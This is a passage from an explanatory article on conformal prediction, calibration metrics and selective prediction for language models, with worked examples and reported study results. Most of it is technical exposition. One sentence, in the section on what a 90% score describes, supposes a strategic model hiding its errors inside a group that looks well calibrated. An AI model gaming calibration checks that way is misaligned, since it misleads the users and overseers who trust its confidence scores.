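Statisticians have approached the problem from another direction, by asking which guarantees are possible without assumptions about the data. Their main tool is conformal prediction. It replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, which statisticians call the coverage. (In work on models that can decline to answer, the same word means the share of questions a model answers.)

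Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. With the simplest version, split conformal prediction, a doctor who wants 90% coverage would proceed as follows:

1. Divide past patients into two groups at random, and use the first group to train a model that predicts the drop in blood pressure.
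2. Run the model on the second group, the calibration set, and record the size of each error. Suppose there are 99 patients in this group.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 6 mmHg, the unit of blood pressure.
4. For a new patient, add and subtract this number from the model's prediction. If the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg, the doctor gives a range of 6 to 18.

For n calibration patients and a coverage of 1 − α, the doctor takes the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration patients and 90% coverage, that is the 90th smallest error. If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so the chance that it is one of the 90 smallest is 90%. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100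 patients is equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the model is terrible, though the ranges will then be wide.

For multiple-choice questions, the method scores each option by how badly it fits the question and keeps every option whose score is below a threshold, so the resulting set might contain one option or several. When only one option remains, its chance of being right isn't necessarily 90%, because that figure is an average over all sets. Suppose 60% of the sets contain a single option and are right 85% of the time, while the others contain several and include the right answer 97.5% of the time. The overall coverage is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.975 = 0.90.

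The 90% is an average over two random draws, one of which is the choice of calibration patients. Once the doctor has settled on 6 mmHg, the resulting ranges have a fixed true coverage. With 99 calibration patients, that coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A larger calibration set would shrink this difference.

The other draw is the new patient, and a larger calibration set doesn't help with that. Suppose 5% of patients are under 25, and the doctor's range is wrong for all of them. If it is right for 94.7% of the others, the overall coverage is still 90%. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives an example from drug development. Ranges for how strongly candidate compounds bind to a target could have the right coverage overall but be too narrow for the most promising compounds, the ones a company is most likely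 to pursue.

### Why a guarantee for every input is out of reach

The patient would prefer a conditional guarantee, in which the range has a 90% chance of being right for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Writing X for the patient's characteristics, Y for the true result and C(X) for the range, this means

Pr[ Y ∈ C(X) | X = x ] ≥ 0.9 for every x.

Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can achieve this for every possible distribution of data. Any method that does must give ranges with infinite average length at almost every x, except for values of x that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. This is because the data contain nobody exactly like this patient. However smoothly the drug seems to work in everyone else, some distribution fits the data equally well but has a very different result for this patient.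 A method that must also be valid for that distribution has to allow for any result.

A doctor could meet the requirement uselessly by ignoring the patient and saying "any number" 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%. Barber and colleagues note that this has 90% coverage for every individual.

*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average of Y at a given x. If Y is 1 when a model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, its average at x is p(x), the chance that the model gets this particular question right, which is the number Bob wanted. Text is made of discrete symbols, so the same prompt can recur, and an auditor can estimate p(x) for a common question by asking it repeatedly. But most long prompts will never have appeared in the auditor's data, so in practice the difficulty is much the same.

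Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker goal: 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, rather than for every individual. A method can achieve this by aiming for 99% coverage overall. If the ranges are wrong for at most 1% of all patients, the error rate in a group that makes up a tenth of the population is at most 0.01/0.10 = 10%, even if all the errors fall in that group. In general, keeping the overall error rate at or below αδ keeps the error rate at or below α in every group with a share of at least δ.

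Barber and colleagues prove that when values of x don't recur, essentially no method can improve on this solution by giving shorter ranges on average. With 98% coverage, all the errors might fall on one tenth of the patients, who would then have an error rate of 20%. No finite amount of data can rule this out for every group.

How much longer the ranges become depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a normal distribution, ranges with 99% coverage are about 57% longer than ranges with 90% coverage. Protecting every group with a share of at least 1% would take 99.9% coverage, which makes the ranges twice as long as at 90%. It would also take at least 999 calibration patients, because with fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of errors on the list, so the range becomes infinite.

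These results concern guarantees that hold without assumptions. If similar patients respond similarly, a method can estimate how much results vary among patients similar to each one and come close to conditional coverage as the data grow. That assumption is plausible for blood pressure but riskier for language models, whose answers can change when someone rewords a question, as Faghih and colleagues found.

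A decision-maker can also check whether the data contain similar cases. Shahbazi and Asudeh check whether the data points closest to a new case are close enough to represent it, and whether their outcomes agree. A poor result on either check raises a distrust score. In their experiments, models made more errors on cases with higher scores. This doesn't give the judge a guarantee about the defendant, but it can give a specific reason for setting a prediction aside, such as that the data contain almost nobody like this person. The method depends on a good measure of similarity, which is easier to find for tables of personal data than for free text.

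### Guarantees for chosen groups

The impossibility results still allow guarantees for a limited collection of groups. If the groups don't overlap, it is enough to calibrate each one separately. A doctor could take the errors for patients under 25 and find the range that covers 90% of them, then do the same for patients aged 25 to 35, and so on.

Each patient might prefer a guarantee about people similar to them. Barber and colleagues show that this can be feasible if the collection of groups isn't too complex for the amount of data. They measure complexity with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. For groups of everyone within some distance of a given point, the VC dimension is one more than the number of characteristics. With ten characteristics it is 11, which is manageable with a large dataset. But researchers often represent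 a piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. With 4,096 numbers, the VC dimension is 4,097. In that case, with about 2,000 calibration examples or fewer, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is no easier to achieve than one for every possible group.

Overlapping groups are harder, because a patient can be both under 25 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues' method calculates the range needed for each group the patient belongs to and uses the widest, which can be far too cautious. Gibbs and colleagues instead give each group an adjustment, and add up the adjustments for all the groups a patient is in. They fit the adjustments together so that the coverage comes out right in every group. If there are k groups and n calibration examples, the coverage in a group with share w is at least 1 − α and at most

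1 − α + k / ((n + 1)w).

With 20 groups and 9,999 calibration examples, a 90% target gives between 90% and 92% coverage in a group that makes up 10% of cases. In a group that makes up 1%, the 90% minimum still holds, but the upper limit is above 100% and so is no use to the doctor. A randomized version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage in every group.

The same method protects against some changes in the mix of inputs. If a clinic starts seeing more diabetics, overall coverage stays at 90% as long as it is 90% among diabetics and among everyone else. But somebody has to list the groups in advance. Correct coverage among diabetics and among people under 25 doesn't ensure correct coverage among diabetics under 25, unless that group is also listed.

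Multicalibration applies a similar idea to confidence scores. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018 that this should hold, within a small tolerance, for every group in a large collection. About 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should then be right among dose questions, and also among questions about children.

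The algorithm starts with any set of confidence scores. It looks for a group and a confidence level where the scores are too high or too low on average, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. The process must end because each correction reduces the average squared error. If every correction is at least five percentage points and affects at least 1% of inputs, each one reduces that error by at least 0.05² × 0.01 = 0.000025. The average squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections. Finding the groups that need correcting is hard when there are too many to check one by one.

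Multicalibration makes the reference class problem less severe. If the pharmacist's model gives 70% confidence, the pharmacist doesn't have to choose between dose questions and questions about children as the reference class, because 70% is about right for both. The 70% figure may still be wrong for children's doses if nobody included that combination among the groups used for calibration.

### Group guarantees for language models

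In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested how much group guarantees help in practice. They gave three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark. The models could abstain when their confidence was below a threshold. The researchers wanted to be 95% confident that at most 10% of the answers given would be wrong. In each of 500 trials, they set the threshold on a random half of the questions and measured the error rate on the other half.

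With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B answered 85% of them with an average error rate of 7%. But its error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of trials, more than the 5% the guarantee allows. Some of this excess may be noise, because the guarantee applies to the true error rate, which each trial estimated from a limited number of questions.

The models exceeded the error target much more often when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested the models on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen's overall error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials, compared with 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. When each difficulty level had its own threshold, Qwen and Llama never exceeded the target, and Gemma did so in 11% of trials.

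The test defined hard questions as those on which the model had low confidence, and the thresholds used the same confidence scores, so this definition could have produced the result. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test using a different model's confidence to define difficulty. The single threshold failed in 31–39% of trials and the separate thresholds in 2–7%, so the original definition wasn't the main cause of the result.

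If each group has its own threshold, and each threshold has a 5% chance of failing, then with many groups at least one is likely to fail. The team's full method therefore divides the 5% among all the groups, including the group that contains every question. It tries the threshold for the narrowest group first and moves to a broader one if the model isn't confident enough to answer. The formal guarantee requires separate calibration data for each level of grouping. The version the team mainly tested reuses the same data, so its guarantee is slightly weaker.

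With the original mix of questions, this method never exceeded the target in 500 trials for Qwen or Llama. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be up to 0.6%. But this method made the models answer far fewer questions. The share Qwen answered fell from 85% to 48%, and Gemma's fell from 29% to 8%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, the models abstained on almost every question when the target was 10%.

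To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a group is below 10%, an auditor needs at least 29 answers from that group, even if all of them are right. If the auditor tests five groups and splits the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion equally among them, each group needs at least 44 answers. The groups a user cares about most, such as questions about children's doses, may be too small to ever provide that many.

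Changing the prompt can also undo the guarantee. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the threshold from the ordinary prompt, the error rate was 20.3%, twice the target. Setting a new threshold for the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but Qwen then answered only 36% of the questions.

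## Confidence scores and calibration

The thresholds in Salem and colleagues' experiments require a confidence score for each answer, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Such a score seems to give Bob information about his own answer, 42, which a benchmark can't. How useful it is to him depends on how the system produces it and how well earlier scores matched the results.

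### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. This takes almost no extra computation, but the result depends on the wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one version understates the model's confidence in the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe a different problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which affects models that reason in writing before they answer. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

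A user can also ask the model how confident it is, which works with any chatbot, even if its owner keeps the token probabilities private. But the model generates this figure as text, like the rest of its output, and the figure can disagree with the token probabilities. Stated figures also tend to be near the top of the range regardless of how well the model performs, according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026).

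Another method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, using simple text matching or a second model. They treated the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, the confidence is 70%. This method takes many runs, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time still gets a confidence of 100%.

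In a second pass, the model receives its own answer and judges whether it is right. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022, in an early study that also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. When checking its answer, the model may repeat its original mistakes. It may also judge its own work too leniently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

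Developers with access to a model's activations can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from those activations whether an answer is right. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of an answer and feed the result to a probe. Training the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

### Calibration error

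If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |,

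where bin b contains n_b of the N answers.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Thirteen were already solved or badly posed. The model then worked on the other 87 for up to three weeks and settled nine, with computer-checked proofs.

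| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The top row contributes 42/87 × 0.477 = 0.23 to the ECE, which totals 0.513 across all five rows. On average, the model's confidence scores were 51 percentage points too high.

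ECE depends on the choice of bins. A wide bin can hide errors because overconfident answers cancel out underconfident ones. Very narrow bins each contain few answers, so chance differences make the error look larger than it is.

### A model that always says 90%

Suppose Bob's model displays "90% confident" after every answer and is right 90% of the time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But Bob would see the same 90% beside a wrong answer as beside a right one, so he would learn nothing from it beyond the benchmark score. Any developer could get perfect calibration this way by printing the model's average accuracy next to each answer.

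A useless confidence score can have a better ECE than a useful one. Subramani and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time. One scoring method gives 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one, so a user could separate them perfectly. Its ECE is 0.25, whereas a method that gives 50% to every answer has a perfect ECE of zero.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, takes both qualities into account. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

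The score splits into three parts. Take all the answers with the same confidence c_k, and let a_k be the share of them that are right. Their average squared error is (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). Let a be the overall accuracy. The average of a_k(1 − a_k) over all answers equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of a_k, so

Brier score = average of (c_k − a_k)² − average of (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so it should be small. The subtracted term, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and it should be large. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy.

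Another model, like Bob's, is right 90% of the time. It gives 99% confidence to four-fifths of its answers and 54% to the rest, and both figures match how often those answers are right.

| | Always says 90% | Says 99% or 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.032 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The bottom row gives a separate measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), of how well the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting ten points from every score leaves it unchanged.

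The model in the conjecture study was very poorly calibrated, but its AUROC was 0.71. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every conjecture a 50% chance. Yet it settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use these scores to decide which conjectures to try first, without treating them as accurate probabilities. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of which used the same method.

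### What a score of 90% describes

Suppose Bob switches to a better model, whose confidence scores vary between answers and are well calibrated. It gives the answer 42 a score of 90%, which means that nine in ten of the answers with this score are right. The answer 42 is still either right or wrong, and the group might, for example, mix equations that the model always gets right with word problems that it gets right 80% of the time.

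The score places Bob's answer in a narrower reference class than "all algebra questions", which is useful, but accuracy can still vary within that class. Multicalibration reduces this problem for groups listed in advance. It would not stop a strategic model from placing its errors inside a group that looks well calibrated overall.

The same confidence score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz about charts. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 out of 100 and got 97.1% of the answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average of 97.8 but got 84.3% right. A user needs a model's record on similar questions to interpret its score, but developers rarely publish one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent models, including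 GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### How training changes confidence

Base language models, which companies later turn into chatbots, have learned only to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this training should make them well calibrated. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, so training should remove the error. This requires the model to be able to largely predict its answer before it starts writing.

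Over 650 experiments tested the theory on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using agreement among sampled answers as the confidence score. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Chat versions were often overconfident. In one family, based on Mistral-7B, the version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version trained further to favour the better-rated of two answers did not. Since both are chat models, this suggests that the difference in calibration comes from the training objective.

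Training on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. The model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. The model solved more problems, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

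Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that a model states its confidence with each answer and loses the squared error of that figure from a base reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. When the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, p, the average reward is p². This increases with p, so the model can't gain by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

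Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. After ordinary training, the model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at spotting errors. Training with a new reward lowered the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

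The improvement was smaller on six kinds of unfamiliar questions, where the ECE was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. A probe on the ordinary model's activations had an ECE of 0.10 on familiar questions but 0.38 on unfamiliar ones. A developer who checks calibration only on the training task could therefore be badly misled.

Ma and colleagues found that this kind of reward reduced accuracy on competition mathematics. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, a training step that improves accuracy conflicts with one that improves calibration. This is compatible with the p² result, which concerns the best final behaviour, not how training reaches it. Their method, which rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and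 matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

### Reasoning and difficult questions

Studies disagree about whether reasoning before answering improves calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, one reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.042, against 0.129 for the chat version, with almost the same accuracy. The chat version put more than 80% of its answers in two confidence bands, centred on 85% and 95%.

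Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, found that written reasoning damaged the calibration of base models on mathematics. The most common answer was nearly always right, but a smaller share of the samples gave it, so the models were underconfident. The two studies measured different things. Reasoning can make stated confidence more accurate than a chat model's while making agreement among samples a poorer guide to correctness than it was in a base model.

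ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than this. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, because it was often highly confident and wrong.

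Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The human got fewer answers right than Gemini but gained more from varying their confidence between questions. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. The human was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 the same way. Varying confidence therefore reduced the human's error by half and Gemini's by 28%.

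### Predicting success on longer tasks

A user may want to know an AI agent's chance of success on a coding job before paying for the attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling easier tasks from harder ones. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family.

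In another test, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine jobs in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The models could solve half of the jobs. After repeated failures, all of them still predicted success more than half the time on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most jobs and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and earned money, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do.

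Agents are also too optimistic about work they have finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then showed each model the resulting code and asked it to estimate the probability that the code was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
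| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These models are about a year old, but the conjecture study found the same overconfidence in a much stronger model. GPT-5.1 was also overconfident on all five agent benchmarks in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), with ECEs between 0.24 and 0.66.

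Average confidence is easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions into more realistic ones, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But a curve that keeps the predictions in the same order can't change the AUROC, which stayed at 0.58. The corrected scores are therefore only slightly more informative than a prediction of 35% every time.

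Better discrimination requires new information about the particular piece of work. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. In one case, a plausible-looking one-line fix got 85% confidence in an ordinary review. It got 25% in the bug-hunting review, which found that a later step would still leave out the new data, and the fix did fail. The same instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about equally on good and bad code, so it did not help separate them. With only 100 tasks, the gain for Claude could be due to chance.

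Models can also learn to assess themselves through training. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B to decide whether to attempt a mathematics problem or pass it to a stronger model. One version, which learned from examples written by a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems. It could solve 81.8%, so its overall estimate was off by only 0.6 percentage points. But it made the right choice on only 79.0% of the problems, compared with the 81.8% it would have achieved by attempting them all. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the right choice on 87.8%.

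## Selective prediction, or answering only when confident

The models that Yang and colleagues trained could pass a problem to a stronger model instead of attempting it. Similarly, a system that uses selective prediction answers only if its confidence score is high enough. Otherwise it abstains, perhaps by writing "I don't know" or by sending the question to a person. Bob would get fewer answers from such a system, but he would have more reason to trust them.

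### Coverage and selective risk

A selective system has two parts. The predictor, f, produces an answer f(x) to each input x. The selector, g, decides whether the user sees it, with g(x) = 1 for answering and g(x) = 0 for abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure the performance of the pair with two numbers:

coverage = Pr[ g(x) = 1 ]

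selective risk = Pr[ f(x) is wrong, given that g(x) = 1 ].

Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 questions and the model gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 20%. The company ranks the answers by confidence and finds only 12 errors among the top 600. If it sets the threshold just below the confidence of the 600th answer, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 12/600, or 2%. The 400 withheld answers include 188 of the 200 errors, but also 212 right answers.

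Other thresholds give other combinations. The 600 and 1,000 rows below come from this example, and the other two show how the rest of the ranking might look.

| Answers given | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 600 | 12 | 60% | 2% |
| 800 | 72 | 80% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve ends at the ordinary error rate, here 20%, when the model answers everything. If the confidence scores were random, the curve would be roughly flat at 20%. If they ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the risk would stay at zero up to 80% coverage. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better.

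### When abstaining is cheaper than answering

The curve shows which combinations are possible, but the company still has to pick one. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out the best choice in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, abstaining costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. The system should answer when this is less than c, which means when

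p > 1 − c/L.

If an employee can handle a question for $5 and a wrong answer costs $100, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs $20, the threshold falls to 75%.

Chow's rule needs an accurate probability. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the probability of its top choice is the best score to compare against a threshold. An overconfident model that applies the rule will answer too often.

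Some errors can also be worse than others. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built a system for checking scientific claims that treats wrongly supporting a claim as worse than wrongly rejecting one. They set no penalty for abstaining. Under Chow's rule, the system would then answer only when it was certain, so they instead try to minimise selective risk at a chosen coverage.

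A model that reasons at length can apply a similar rule before it has finished. In *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a probe on the model's activations estimates after every token the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops when this chance falls below the value of a fallback, such as asking a human expert. Stopping early can be a mistake, because a model sometimes recovers from a bad start.

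Davidov and colleagues tested this on competition-level mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 43% of the problems right. When the system abandoned 90% of its attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. But those right answers covered only about 9% of all the problems, so the system had given up roughly four-fifths of the right answers it could have produced.

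### A threshold with a guarantee

It's hard to put a price on some mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that has to decide when to hand control back to the driver. They let the user choose a maximum selective risk, r\*, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. Their procedure uses m labelled examples and works as follows:

1. Rank the examples by the model's confidence.
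2. Put the threshold in the middle of the ranking, and count the answers and errors above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk. This is the error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors would be only δ/k, where k is log₂ m, rounded up.
4. If the bound is below r\*, lower the threshold so that the model answers more. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for k rounds.

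Any of the k bounds could be wrong by chance, so the procedure divides δ equally among them. The confidence scores only need to rank the answers and don't have to be calibrated. If they rank badly, the final bound may not meet the target, so the user has to check it.

The company in the earlier example has 1,000 labelled answers, so k is 10. If it accepts a 5% chance of failure, each round gets 0.5%. With 12 errors in 600 answers, the upper bound on selective risk is then about 4%, so the company can't promise 2% at 60% coverage. To guarantee 2%, it might have to raise the threshold until no errors remain above it, and it would still need at least 263 answers there.

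Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 labelled photographs to set thresholds for ResNet-50, an image classifier, with a δ of 0.1%. With selective risk limited to 10%, the model could classify 65% of new photographs. With a 2% limit, it could classify only 26%. When the model could name five categories and only one had to be right, coverage at the 2% limit was 59%.

The guarantee is an average over accepted answers, so a particular answer the user sees may have less than a 98% chance of being right. The errors could fall mostly on one small group of questions, such as those about children's medicines. The guarantee also depends on future inputs coming from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

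### Answers that are never wrong

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a special case in which a selective system can avoid all errors. The system starts with a set of candidate rules, keeps those that fit the training data, and answers only when they all agree.

Suppose a drug is safe up to some dose and unsafe above it. Tests show that 10, 20 and 30 mg are safe and that 50 and 60 mg are unsafe, so the cutoff must be between 30 and 50 mg. Every cutoff in that range makes 25 mg safe and 55 mg unsafe, so the system answers for both doses. Some make 40 mg safe and others make it unsafe, so the system abstains. It answers only when every possible cutoff gives the same result, and one of those cutoffs is the true one, so its answers can't be wrong.

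This argument assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that the labels contain no mistakes. If the real cutoff is 28 mg and a laboratory wrongly recorded 30 mg as safe, the system will confidently call 29 mg safe. If the real cutoff depends on the patient's weight, no single cutoff is correct, and the system can again be wrong about a dose even when all its rules agree.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other method that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. With a finite number of candidate rules, they also bound how often the system abstains, and doubling the training data roughly halves that bound. With infinitely many candidates, there is no such guarantee in general. Even when the candidates are only straight-line boundaries between two classes, some distributions of data force any error-free method to abstain on everything. Other distributions allow far more answers,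 including mixtures of bell curves, for which they prove a minimum on how often the system answers.

A language model doesn't meet these assumptions. Its training text contains mistakes, and nobody knows whether any setting of its parameters would answer every question correctly. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv later dropped the assumption of noise-free data. Their learner can match the best rule in its set by abstaining on some inputs, but that rule may be wrong.

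### Letting a model check its own answers

Selective prediction for language models depends on how well a confidence score ranks their answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested five small models on multiple-choice questions. After a model chose an option, Phalod asked it whether that option was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score. He compared this self-check with the average and total log-probability of the tokens in the chosen option, neither of which needs a second pass.

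The self-check helped Qwen-7B, the strongest of the five, much more on the science questions of ARC-Challenge than on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. For each score, the table shows Qwen-7B's error rate on the half of the questions that scored highest.

| Confidence score | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average token score | 36.2% | 39.2% |
| Self-check | 12.1% | 35.1% |
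| Total token score | 14.8% | 25.7% |

Using the total also changes which option the model picks, so part of the improvement in the last row may come from better answers. A developer could still get most of the benefit on ARC-Challenge, and a much larger benefit on TruthfulQA, without the second pass.

The self-check made things worse for some models. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B had an AUROC of 0.36, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The results may differ between benchmarks because a model can notice a slip in its reasoning on a second look but will repeat a misconception it has learned. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, since the two sets of questions differ in other ways. The results also come from small models and may not apply to much stronger ones.

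### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". To find out whether this works better than a threshold, they have to compare the two at the same coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. It might match the first model's 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions where it was most confident.

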